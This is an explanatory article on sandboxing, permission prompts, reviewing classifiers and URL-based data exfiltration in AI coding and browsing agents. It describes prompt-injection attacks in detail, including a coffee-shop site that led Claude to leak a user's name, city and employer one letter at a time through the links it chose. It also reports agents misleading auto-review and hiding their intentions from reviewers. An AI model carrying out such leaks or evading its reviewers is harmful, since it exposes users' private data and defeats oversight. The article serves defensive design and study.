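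Wang and Zheng ran ten checks against these rules, and all ten came out as the policy required. The checks covered reads and writes inside and outside the permitted folders, connections to listed and unlisted hosts, access to a private folder by two parts of one task, and limits on processes and memory. Wang and Zheng derived the checks from their own threat model, and Wang's company, Multikernel Technologies, develops the tool. The rules work in simple cases, which the filesystem server's rules did not, but the checks give little evidence of how they would hold up against a determined attacker.

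People often reject sandboxes as slow, so the speed measurements matter more for the wider argument. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and a Docker container took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same short command. Supervision raised the time for a small network round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, but that delay is small compared with a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Python, Node and two common build and test tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders. Wang and Zheng leave a systematic test of other tools to future work.

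Sandlock, like Landlock and Bubblewrap, still runs the command on Ana's own kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let the command escape. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, for hostile programs from many customers on one machine.

### Hard links and mounts

Some ways out of a workspace don't involve a symbolic link. If `old.txt` in the workspace is a hard link to Ana's diary (a second name for the same file), it passes a path check because its resolved path is `/home/ana/shop/old.txt`, inside the workspace. openat2 will open the file with any of the three flags, and Landlock and Bubblewrap treat it as part of the workspace.

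This risk is smaller than it sounds. Git stores symbolic links but not hard links, so Ana cannot receive a hard link to her diary by cloning a stranger's repository. Someone with access to the diary has to create the link on her machine. A command in a sandbox might try, but Landlock requires a separate permission to link or move files between folders, and under Bubblewrap the diary has no path inside the sandbox that the command could link to.

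Ana is more likely to have hard links created by pnpm, and editing one of those files in place changes the library for every project that shares it. The filesystem server's renaming happens to avoid this, because it puts a new file under the old name and leaves the shared copy unchanged.

Mounts raise a similar problem for whole folders. A bind mount makes a folder appear in a second place, so if someone mounts Ana's photo archive at `/home/ana/shop/archive`, a path check treats it as an ordinary subfolder. openat2 has a further flag, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`, that blocks crossing into a mount, though the Linux manual warns that bind mounts are also widely used. Landlock extends permission for the workspace to a folder mounted inside it, and Bubblewrap likewise makes folders mounted there available in the sandbox.

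Overlay file systems merge several folders into one view. According to Salaün, a Landlock rule for one of the underlying folders does not apply to the merged view, and a rule for the merged view does not apply to the underlying folders. If a harness uses an overlay, its rules have to cover the view that the agent will use.

Creating a bind mount normally takes administrator rights, so a mount in the workspace is usually there because someone deliberately set up the machine that way. A harness can reasonably treat it as part of the boundary. It can't reasonably do the same with a symbolic link, because any repository can contain one.

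### Addresses on the network

A refusing harness blocks every network connection except those to hosts on an allowlist. If Ana's list contains only `docs.example.org` and the agent requests a page there, the harness looks up the host's numerical address. It refuses the request if that address belongs to the machine itself, such as `127.0.0.1`, or to a private network, such as those beginning with `192.168`. This check is the standard defence against request forgery, and it has to come after the lookup because the name alone doesn't show which address it resolves to.

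The harness must then connect to the address it has just checked, because a second lookup can return a different one. This is the same race that occurs with files, and OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in Codex's filter. Wang and Zheng avoid it by looking up each permitted host once, when the sandbox starts, and keeping that answer for as long as the command runs. This makes Sandlock less flexible. It needs a definite address for each host, so Ana cannot permit every subdomain of `example.org` with one entry. A service that changes address during a long run would presumably become unreachable.

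Redirects need the same treatment, because checking only the first address would let the agent continue from `docs.example.org` to `files.example.net`. A harness can turn off automatic following and run every check on each new address. Or it can enforce the list when the agent connects, as Sandlock does, so that a redirect to another host is another connection to approve. Either way, the agent can't get the manual from `files.example.net` until Ana adds that host.

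Sandboxes vary greatly in how precisely they can separate permitted destinations from others. Landlock's own network rules filter by port number, not by host, so allowing port 443, which secure websites use, allows access to most of the web. Checking IP addresses is more precise, but many sites can share one address. Wang and Zheng point out that an attacker's service may share an address with a permitted one.

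Sandlock can also filter by host name, path and type of request, which would let an agent read from a site without posting to it. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the command trusts a certificate from the sandbox, so that a local proxy can decrypt and inspect the request. Decryption is optional, and without it Sandlock checks only the address of an encrypted connection.

### Handles instead of names

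All these checks start with a name that a stranger may have chosen. The capability approach that Hardy preferred removes the name. A trusted program opens the files and folders that a task needs and passes handles for them to the agent. The agent cannot look up anything else, so it cannot request Ana's diary and the harness does not have to refuse such a request.

At Tymshare, the user would have had to open the debugging file before calling the compiler, and the system would have refused to open the billing file.

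Ordinary systems already do some of this. For example, openat2 with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` treats an open folder much like a capability for everything below it. Wang and Zheng name Capsicum, a capability-based sandbox first built for FreeBSD, as the closest predecessor to their work.

People also use a form of it whenever they upload a file to a website. The page cannot browse the disk, so the browser opens a file picker, and the page receives only the file the person chooses. Choosing the file grants access, so the person doesn't have to answer a separate permission prompt. Similarly, when a task needs Ana's tax return, a harness could let her choose it in a window that the harness controls, then pass the open file to the agent.

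With a picker, Ana starts from the file she has in mind instead of judging a path the agent proposes, as she would in the usual permission prompt. She could still choose `latest.txt` in a downloaded project without knowing that it leads to her diary, so the picker should also show the resolved target.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had a similar-looking feature called "roots", which let an application send a server a list of the folders it considered relevant. The specification suggests a picker for choosing them, but it describes roots as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism", and a server keeps whatever disk access it already had. The filesystem server could take its permitted folders from roots, according to Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, but its own path checks then provided the protection.

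In July 2026 MCP deprecated roots. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) proposed the change because few applications supported roots, servers did not have to respect them, and other ways of naming a folder were more explicit. It added that roots give a server information about the user's file system, which could help a malicious server look for files outside them. MCP's *Provide roots* tells developers that the feature has no replacement and that they should give servers paths directly. These paths are also names, which the server still has to check.

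Capabilities have limits as well. A coding agent has to explore, so in practice it needs a handle to a whole folder, which gives it access to everything inside. Handles also don't control what the agent does with what it reads. If it can open the tax return and also reach a website, a prompt injection may cause it to send the return to that website.

Sandlock offers a partial remedy by letting a developer split a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private files without any network access, while another uses the network and receives only what the first passes along. Wang and Zheng caution that a compromised stage can still influence the data it passes on, and that the developer has to split the task sensibly.

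### Needs that nobody foresaw

The usual objection to refusal is that someone has to write the policy before the agent has decided what to do. Wang and Zheng accept that this is a problem. In their example, an agent installs a project's packages and then runs its tests. The installation needs network access and permission to write to the dependency folder, but the tests should have neither. A single policy for both steps will be too broad for the tests or too narrow for the installation.

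Wang and Zheng offer two ways around this. The first is to withdraw permissions during the run. The program that manages the sandbox can cut off the network when it detects that the tests have started. They admit that a hostile program can disguise the name of the command it runs, so recognising the command only helps with timing, and the protection comes from Sandlock removing access.

The second answer is to give each command its own policy. A harness starts a new process for every shell command, often dozens of times in a task, and a sandbox takes only 5 milliseconds to create, so each command can have a new one. A policy fixed at launch then stays fixed for only one command, which may last a few seconds. This answers the objection better because the harness can give the package installer network access without giving it to the tests.

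Neither method helps when a command needs a folder nobody listed, as Rust's tools did in Antigravity's strict mode. Landlock cannot widen the permissions of a running process, so the command fails. Zhong and colleagues counted 41 reports of sandboxes that suited the work badly. Some blocked builds or tests, and some left files inside the boundary exposed. They found that harnesses often offer to rerun a blocked command without a sandbox, and that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off permanently.

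Those offers handle a refusal poorly, because accepting one removes the whole boundary to supply one missing folder. A harness could instead report the resolved path the command needed, let Ana add that folder to the policy, and restart the command. The model would have no part in the change. This would give svenknobloch and Matej the adjustable boundary they wanted, but Ana would still have to be there to change it, so a task left running overnight would stop at the first missing folder.

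A sandbox can sometimes let a write proceed instead of stopping it. Sandlock can divert a command's changes into a separate copy, which the user later applies or discards, so a bad edit to a permitted folder can be undone. Reads and network requests can't be undone this way.

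## The case for asking a person or a reviewing model at each crossing

Rust keeps its tools in the user's home folder, which may also hold private files such as a diary. If a harness follows every path outside the trusted environment, it exposes the diary, but refusing them all can block tools that a build needs. Supporters of asking conclude that no single rule suits every crossing. They want the harness to stop when a path or address leads outside and refer the decision to a person or reviewing model with context on the task.

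Zhong and colleagues reached a similar view from their reports of agents misusing files. They counted rigid policies as a cause in 130 of the 290 reports. Rigid policies fail because the files an agent needs depend on the task and are hard to predict. Some were loose enough to let agents overwrite credential files, while others were so strict that people switched protection off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

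Asking also avoids the restart that a refusal requires, because a command that waits for an answer can continue from the same point.

### What a useful question contains

A useful prompt shows the resolved target, as Wiz argued in its complaint about Claude Code. When Ana's agent asks to read the link `latest.txt`, the prompt should show her that it leads to `/home/ana/diary.txt`.

Ana also needs to know the operation, since she may be happy for the agent to read her shared settings but not to change them. The name of the program helps too, because she would expect Git to read her Git settings but would not expect a script that came with a new library to do so.

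Finally, she has to know how long her answer will last. In Claude Code, the duration of "don't ask again" depends on what she approves. According to Anthropic, approval to change files ends with the session, but approval of a shell command or a web domain is saved in a settings file and usually applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository. Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything that approval would allow. If Ana approves several chained commands at once, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each command that needed approval.

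### Commands and their effects

When a coding agent wants to run a shell command, the approval prompt usually shows the command's text, which doesn't always make clear which files the command will touch. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file just above the project folder. Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it with the standard tool `sed`, and searched for the result. The prompt also included an option to skip future approvals for `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Choosing that option would have approved in-place edits to other files too.

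Short commands can hide just as much. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but anyone who approves it approves whatever code the script contains. Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness, because blocking `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, leaves many other ways to delete them. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which uninformative approval prompts contributed to the problem.

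It would have been much simpler to ask about the effect, namely whether the program may write to the file, because the answer would apply whichever command touched the file. But the harness receives only the text of a shell command, so this check has to happen in something that handles every file access, such as the file system.

### Progressive permission in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that asks in this way. The agent's commands can reach files on the real disk only through YoloFS. The user can give any path one of five policies.

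| Policy | Reading or running a file | Changing a file |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `write-ask` | Allowed | Asks the user |
| `read-only` | Allowed | Refused |
| `ask` | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| `deny` | Refused | Refused |

None of these policies can grant access that Ana's account lacks. A file without its own policy inherits one from the closest folder above it that has one. Suppose Ana sets `ask` on `/home/ana`, `allow` on `/home/ana/shop` and `read-only` on `/home/ana/media`. The agent can edit the project freely and view the pictures under `media` without changing them, but it needs Ana's permission to read her diary. These three rules cover thousands of files, and she can add exceptions as they come up. Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission.

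Suppose the agent runs a build, and a script in one of the project's libraries tries to read Ana's login key, `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa`. Neither the key nor the `.ssh` folder has its own policy, so YoloFS applies the `ask` policy from `/home/ana`. Before the script receives any of the key, YoloFS pauses the part of the program that made the request and sends the path, the operation and the program's name to a separate tool, which asks Ana whether to allow the read.

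Ana chooses "Deny and do not ask again". The read fails, and YoloFS gives the key its own `deny` policy, which it saves in a configuration file for later sessions on the project. If Ana had not answered in time, YoloFS would also have denied the read, so that the agent did not wait forever. YoloFS records the request and the result in a log that Ana can check in her final review. The agent can also use the log, because the command's own output may not show why the command failed.

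If the build had needed Rust's tools instead, Ana could have allowed the read, and the build would have continued. Landlock can't wait for her approval, because it has to allow or deny the read immediately under its existing rules.

Only the user can answer these questions. YoloFS recognises the agent's processes by their view of the file system and rejects their attempts to answer a question or change a policy. A prompt injection might therefore make the agent request the key, but the agent can't approve its own request.

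YoloFS guards only part of the trust boundary. It controls files but not network connections, and listing the names in a folder does not trigger a question.

### Why writes can wait

YoloFS also uses staging, which keeps the agent's writes off the real disk until Ana has reviewed them. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and applies the changes to the copy. It keeps a map from each changed path to its current contents, which may be a copy in the store or a file on the real disk. If the agent deletes a file, the map marks it as absent. The agent's commands use this map, so they run as if the changes were already permanent. Renaming even a very large file only changes the map.

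At the end of the task, Ana can see which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted. She can commit the changes to the disk, discard them, or leave them for later. The agent can't commit or discard them itself.

In the meantime, the agent can undo its own mistakes. By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed. If a command meant only to tidy the code deletes two documents, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so Ana can still see what the command did.

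Staging makes it much safer to allow a write outside the project. Suppose a script adds a harmful line to Ana's `~/.zshrc`. A terminal she opens outside YoloFS still reads the original file, and she can discard the change during her review. But staging can't protect a secret once a script has read it. Ana therefore has to decide about her login key before the script reads it, while she can decide about many writes together at the end, provided she notices the bad ones in the list.

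### Extra folders and hosts in current products

Claude Code and Codex let users approve some access in advance by naming extra folders and hosts. In Claude Code, users can add a folder when they start the program, during a session, or in a settings file. The agent can then read ordinary files there without asking, and edits follow the same rules as in the project. A downloaded project can also list extra folders in its shared settings. According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows that list when it asks whether to trust the project, and the list has no effect until the user agrees.

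Claude Code's file tools block edits to a path that is itself a link and direct the agent to the link's target. The agent then has to request the real path, so any question about the edit can include the path of the file that would change.

Codex has a beta feature that lets users add workspace folders and mark individual paths as readable, writable or denied. If two rules overlap, the one for the more specific path applies, as in YoloFS. OpenAI gives the example of a user who denies access to `~/Documents` but lets the agent write in one folder inside it.

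In Claude Code, by contrast, a deny rule overrides an allow rule even if the allow rule is more specific. If Ana denied access to everything under `/home/ana`, an allow rule couldn't make an exception for `media`, and the agent's file tools couldn't read her project either. In manual mode, she can leave her home folder without a rule, so that the file tools prompt her for permission, and add `media` as an extra folder. This is less convenient, but she can be sure no allow rule will reopen a folder she has denied.

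Both products use rules based on the host name for web addresses. A rule for `example.org` doesn't cover `docs.example.org`, although a user can write a wider rule that covers subdomains. In Codex, a deny rule for a host always overrides an allow rule, which isn't true of its folder rules. OpenAI says its network policy for running Codex internally allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

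In Claude Code, a rule for a web domain controls only the built-in tool for fetching pages, so a shell command can still download a page from that domain. In manual mode with the sandbox on, Claude Code also asks before a sandboxed command contacts a host that isn't on the sandbox's list.

### Questions that get automatic answers

The main objection to asking is that people stop reading the questions. Zhong and colleagues found 80 reports in which users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click without checking.

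A careful reviewer would also approve most prompts, because most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users are careless. Anthropic compares it with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude Code proposes how to do a task. This shows that users are willing to say no, but they may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because the plan is dangerous.

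Designers reply that these systems can ask fewer questions, each about a concrete effect. In its evaluation, YoloFS asked nothing about work inside the project, and an answer about an outside path applied to whichever command used that path next. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer than half as many answers as Claude Code alone, though no fewer than Codex. OpenAI gives similar advice in its documentation, under which Ana should add a neighbouring project's folder to the boundary if she uses it on purpose and Codex keeps requesting access to it.

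Asking fewer questions doesn't help if nobody is there to answer them. YoloFS denies access if the user doesn't answer in time, so asking an absent user has the same result as refusing.

### When a second model answers

Anthropic and OpenAI have each built a mode in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's requests; OpenAI calls its version Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues that frequent prompts make Codex less secure, because users respond by switching to full access, writing rules that approve too much, or approving commands they don't understand. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command that began with `python`.

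They also argue for giving the decision to a separate model. The main agent's job is to finish the task, so it may treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead, which makes its decisions easier to test and monitor.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a system for handling requests that would otherwise wait for the user's approval, such as edits outside the permitted folders, blocked network connections, and visits to new websites in the browser. The system does not review actions that the sandbox already allows. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

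In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model is a classifier that checks many actions before they run, including some inside the workspace. Permission rules apply first, but Anthropic sets aside allow rules so broad that they would let almost any command skip the classifier. The classifier treats as trusted the working folder and the remote copies of the repository that the user had configured when the session began, but not remotes the agent adds later. According to Anthropic, it also blocks uploads to a company's other repositories or storage until someone adds them to the classifier's settings.

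The two reviewers receive different information. Codex's reviewer gets the exact request and a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages and relevant tool results. It can check files for missing context, but it doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. According to a summary on mythos.one, Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This is meant to stop a compromised agent from persuading the classifier to approve its actions.

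A tool result might explain why a build needs an outside folder, but it might also contain an injected instruction aimed at the reviewer. Leaving out tool results keeps such an instruction from reaching the reviewer directly, but it also removes the explanation, and the agent still writes the commands that the classifier reads. Li and colleagues likewise found in their experiments on coding agents that a model-based permission monitor received text the agent controlled.

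An agent can sometimes continue its task after a denial. OpenAI tells Codex to find a safer approach or ask the user, and not to seek the same result by a workaround. Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If a review produces no answer, neither product carries out the action.

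The makers also say that automatic review lets longer tasks run without interruption. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer reports that work across several repositories no longer stalls on requests for folder access. Anthropic also reports that, in a study it commissioned, the classifier caught more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and an agent that hides its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. In *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, OpenAI still advises people to start most tasks with manual approval.

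Even in auto mode, Anthropic reserves some decisions for the user. For example, if the agent writes to a path in the workspace and a linked folder takes the write outside, Claude Code asks the user instead of the classifier and shows the resolved path, unless a rule already allows the write. Reads outside the workspace need no prompt in this mode, but the first time one happens, Claude Code offers to turn on the setting that blocks them.

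## The case for judging web addresses by where they came from

Ana can list the folders her project needs, but she can't list every website an agent will need to answer a question. If she asks why a software release was delayed, the answer may be on a site she has never heard of. An allowlist short enough for her to check would block most research of this kind, and asking her to approve every new site would constantly interrupt it.

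Some designers want the harness to judge each address separately. It would check where the address came from, such as a search result or the model's own output, and whether opening it serves the user's task. These designers give less weight to the site's reputation, because a request can leak private data through the address alone.

### How reading a page sends data out

Software requests a page by sending the page's address to a server, and most servers log the addresses they receive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of someone who asks where to find cars nearby and gets a link ending in `car_search/London`. ChatGPT has information that this person lives in London, and opening the link passes that information to the car site.

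The disclosure is useful in this case, but a prompt injection could lead the model to put an email address or the title of a private document in a web address, which the site's owner could then read in the log. A tool that can only read pages can therefore leak private information, even if the agent has no permission to upload or post anything.

The user may not notice, because software often requests addresses in the background to show an image or preview. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can fetch a preview as soon as an agent posts a link, before anyone clicks it.

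*Silent Egress* (2026) measured this kind of leak in a small test agent that previewed addresses automatically. The user asked only for a summary of a page that contained hidden instructions. In about 89% of 480 runs, the agent sent private data to a server that the researchers controlled. The agent used a small model, had the private data in plain view, and received the page's raw text. These conditions favoured the attack, so the figure is a poor guide to how often commercial products leak.

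### Addresses that were already public

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a check that compares addresses with an index of the public web. A crawler builds the index by scanning public pages, as a search engine does, and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, it checks whether the crawler has already seen that exact address. If so, the page loads; otherwise, ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

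An address that exists independently of Ana's conversation is unlikely to contain her secrets. The crawler may well have visited `https://docs.example.org/manual`, but it won't have visited that URL with her email address added to the end.

OpenAI considered using a list of trusted sites and gave two reasons why it would not be enough. One is that a link on a trusted site can redirect elsewhere. The security company Tenable found this weakness in an earlier version of ChatGPT's check, which always accepted addresses on bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com links that forward visitors to other sites, so the check in effect accepted any site that Bing listed.

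OpenAI's other reason is that people visit far more than a handful of well-known sites, so with a strict list, users would see frequent warnings and learn to click through them. This objection also applies to the index, though probably less often. Some site owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT then asks for confirmation of every link to those sites. A page published an hour ago may also be missing from the index.

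The check aims only to stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through an address. OpenAI says the check does not guarantee that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the best attacks now resemble con artists' tricks, and that filters that scan incoming text usually miss them. One such attack, an email written as a routine request about employee records, worked in half of the tests. OpenAI therefore uses this check to try to limit the damage a deceived agent can do. It uses the same mechanism for page visits in its Atlas browser and in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks.

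### Addresses that the model did not write

Anthropic's `web_fetch`, the tool Claude uses to read web pages, instead accepts an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation. When Anthropic released the tool to developers in September 2025, permitted sources included the user's messages, search results and pages fetched earlier. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude could not open an address it had composed itself.

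This rule blocks the simplest leak without relying on the model's judgement. Willison (2025) observed in *Claude API* that an attacker typically wants the model to add private data to an address and then open it. The combined address has not appeared anywhere before, so the tool won't open it. The rule also lets Ana paste in an address that no crawler has seen, such as a draft page on her own site.

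But the harness can be wrong about who supplied an address. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, pointed out that many applications insert untrusted text, such as an incoming email, into the user's message. The tool would then treat a stranger's link as one the user had provided. Anthropic warned that some risk remains and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data.

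The results of other tools can also hide where an address came from. If a developer gives Claude a tool that runs code, Claude can write code that prints an address, and by default `web_fetch` will accept it because it appeared in a tool result. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese version of its current guide, describes this gap and a setting that lets developers exclude particular tools or whole categories of source. `web_fetch` also rejects addresses that seem to contain a password or access key, unless the user or developer supplied it.

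### When the choice of link is the message

In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that Claude could leak personal details without writing an address. `web_fetch` accepted links from pages it had already fetched, and a site's owner decides which links its pages contain. dyb's *The Read-Only Lie* describes how Paul built a website for a fictional coffee shop, with links standing for letters, and told Claude in the site's text that it had to navigate letter by letter to identify its user.

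Each fetch obeyed the rule because the link was on a page Claude had read. But the sequence of links Claude chose spelled out information from its memory of earlier conversations, and Paul could read it in the site's log. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that this information revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The site served these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked it in a browser would have seen nothing odd.

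Claude had inferred the city from the name of a school hackathon, according to dyb, a blogger who analysed the attack. Paul had never stated the city directly, so a filter that searched each outgoing address for stored personal facts would have missed it. The filter would also have missed the name, which was sent one letter at a time.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it then removed the tool's ability to follow links from the pages it fetched. That change seems to apply only to Claude's own chat app, since Anthropic's developer products still allow such links by default. The table compares two of those products. Developers use the Messages API to call Claude from their own software, while Anthropic runs the agent for them in Managed Agents. The Managed Agents rules date from 7 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

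| Where the address has appeared | Messages API, by default | Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| A user's message | Accepted | Accepted |
| A search result | Accepted | Accepted |
| A page fetched earlier | Accepted | Accepted |
| Output of a developer's own tool | Accepted | Refused for tools such as the shell |
| Only Claude's own output | Refused | Refused |

Messages API developers can turn off any of the accepted sources. Since 20 October, administrators can also disable `web_fetch` for their whole organisation or limit it to certain domains, and in Managed Agents those limits also apply to redirects. The looser default is tolerable for an agent that has no private data, but a developer who gives an agent customer records and keeps that default takes the risk that Paul demonstrated.

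### How many bits a link can carry

Information theory limits how much an agent can leak by choosing a link. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If an agent follows one of *n* links on a page, the server receives one of *n* possible requests, so the choice reveals at most log₂(*n*) bits, or one bit for two links and two bits for four. Paul's pages offered 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each fetch could leak up to about 4.75 bits.

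If an agent fetches one of *n* links *k* times, the server can distinguish *n*ᵏ sequences, so it can receive at most *k* × log₂(*n*) bits. dyb estimates that the name, employer and city came to about 30 characters. Thirty fetches at 4.75 bits each give about 143 bits.

The figure of 143 bits is an upper limit. The site received less than that because some letters are much more common than others in names, and the agent might also refuse or choose the wrong link, which would lower the total further. The point at which the agent stops also gives the site information, but counting it adds less than a tenth of a bit.

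Many secrets fit well within a limit of 143 bits, even though Ana's whole disk would not. A ten-digit phone number holds about 33 bits, so seven choices, each among 27 links, are enough to send it. A single choice between two links can reveal whether Ana has a particular illness.

Designers can reduce how much data an attacker can extract by allowing fewer fetches. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) described a similar attack that leaked one character per address. At the time, ChatGPT would open only ten addresses per prompt, so an attacker could get at most ten characters from each prompt. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of fetches but sets no cap by default. A cap of ten would also cut short many legitimate research tasks.

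### What the limit means for a public index

An address that the model writes freely can carry far more information than a choice of link. Anthropic's tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If each character could take 64 values, one address could carry up to 1,500 bits, about ten times as much as Paul's 30 fetches. OpenAI's index and Anthropic's ban on composed addresses both remove this channel.

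The index still leaves the smaller leak open. If a site has *m* pages in OpenAI's index, ChatGPT can open any of them automatically, and the choice can reveal up to log₂(*m*) bits to the site's owner. The size of the whole index doesn't affect this limit, because the owner can't see requests to other people's sites.

OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Embrace The Red adds that a large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit, and that someone could assign meanings to thousands of pages.

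| Indexed pages on one site | Most bits per fetch | Fetches needed for 143 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 143 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 8 |

Checking links against a public index makes an attack harder to prepare. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a report on a flaw that the security company Radware found, an earlier ChatGPT check accepted addresses that differed from a known one by a single added character. An attacker could exploit that flaw without any indexed pages. OpenAI's fix included checking links from emails against a public index, so an attacker now has to get the pages indexed in advance. That would deter casual attackers more than patient ones.

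Embrace The Red also suggests that the agent not visit the same address twice in a session. With 27 fixed pages, the server's owner could then learn at most about 93 bits from the whole session, enough to record the order in which the agent visited all 27. If the requests reached the server out of order, the owner would learn only which pages the agent had opened, which is at most 27 bits. The limit would be higher for a site with more pages.

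Some services already avoid repeat requests, though apparently to save time and money. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put test pages on their own servers and recorded every request from several AI services. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sometimes answered one user's question from a page they had fetched for another, and answers could reflect an old copy for 30 minutes to more than a day. When a service uses a stored copy, the site's owner doesn't see the agent's choice. But the services treated addresses with different endings as different pages, so a site can avoid the stored copies by offering new addresses. An index blocks those new addresses, so an index and stored copies are more useful together than separately.

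Neither measure helps if a product doesn't apply it. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's earlier check was once missing from the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS.

### Limiting a browser to sites that serve the task

Agents that work inside a person's browser can do more damage because they can use accounts the person is already logged in to. Google's Chrome has such an agent, called auto browse. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported its launch on 28 January 2026.

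Browsers normally keep sites apart by origin, the combination of a web address's scheme (such as `https`), host and port. Despite the name, an origin doesn't depend on who supplied the address. A page from one origin usually can't read a page from another, but an agent that reads both can carry data between them.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each task. The model may read content from origins in the read-only set, and may also click and type on origins in the read-writable set. Suppose Ana asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and add them to a basket at an online grocer. The recipe site belongs in the read-only set and the grocer in the read-writable one. Her webmail is in neither, so instructions hidden in a recipe can't make the agent read her messages. Chrome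 also hides from the model any embedded content that comes from unlisted origins, such as an advertisement on the recipe page.

When the agent wants to visit a new origin, a separate model checks whether the site is relevant to Ana's request. This model has no access to web pages, so an attacker can't communicate with it directly through a page. A related model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of each action the agent proposes and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. Parker says the critic has less context than the agent but a simpler job. An attacker could still try to influence the critic indirectly by getting the agent to propose a harmful action that looks like part of the task.

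Checking only whether a site is relevant would not stop data from leaking through an address, because a relevant site can also log what it receives. Chrome therefore applies a fixed rule, similar to OpenAI's, that restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password or completes a purchase.

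Unlike the full design, the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so Chrome's agent could click and type on any site it could read. This would still keep the agent out of Ana's webmail, but a malicious recipe page might get it to type details from the grocer's site into a form.

In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) listed the critic and the restriction to relevant origins among Chrome's protections for agents. Chrome's history now also labels pages the agent opened in the background. Berschadski did not mention a separate read-only set, so it is unclear whether Google has added one. Neither account gives figures for how often the relevance check lets in a bad site or blocks a useful one.

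### Following the data instead of the address

Chrome's critic draws partly on CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues. CaMeL is an example of information-flow control, which tracks data as it moves through a system and restricts where it can go.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a system in which a planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. When the program needs information from untrusted pages, it calls a reading model that has no tools. The software running the program labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call. If the program tries to put a sentence from Ana's diary into a web address, the sentence still has its label, so the policy can block the request.

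In principle, this can also deal with Paul's attack. If the reading model receives only a page when it selects a link, it has no information about Ana that its choice could reveal. If the program also gives it her diary, the diary's label should carry over to the link.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as much more secure than three simpler defences on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that includes prompt injections, with a fairly modest loss in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a much worse trade-off when CaMeL was rerun. It blocked every attack with its policies on, but its success at ordinary tasks collapsed. Some attacks succeeded when the policies were off. A newer design called RANDORI achieved near-perfect security and completed about as many tasks as the baseline, so the loss may not be inherent in the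 approach.

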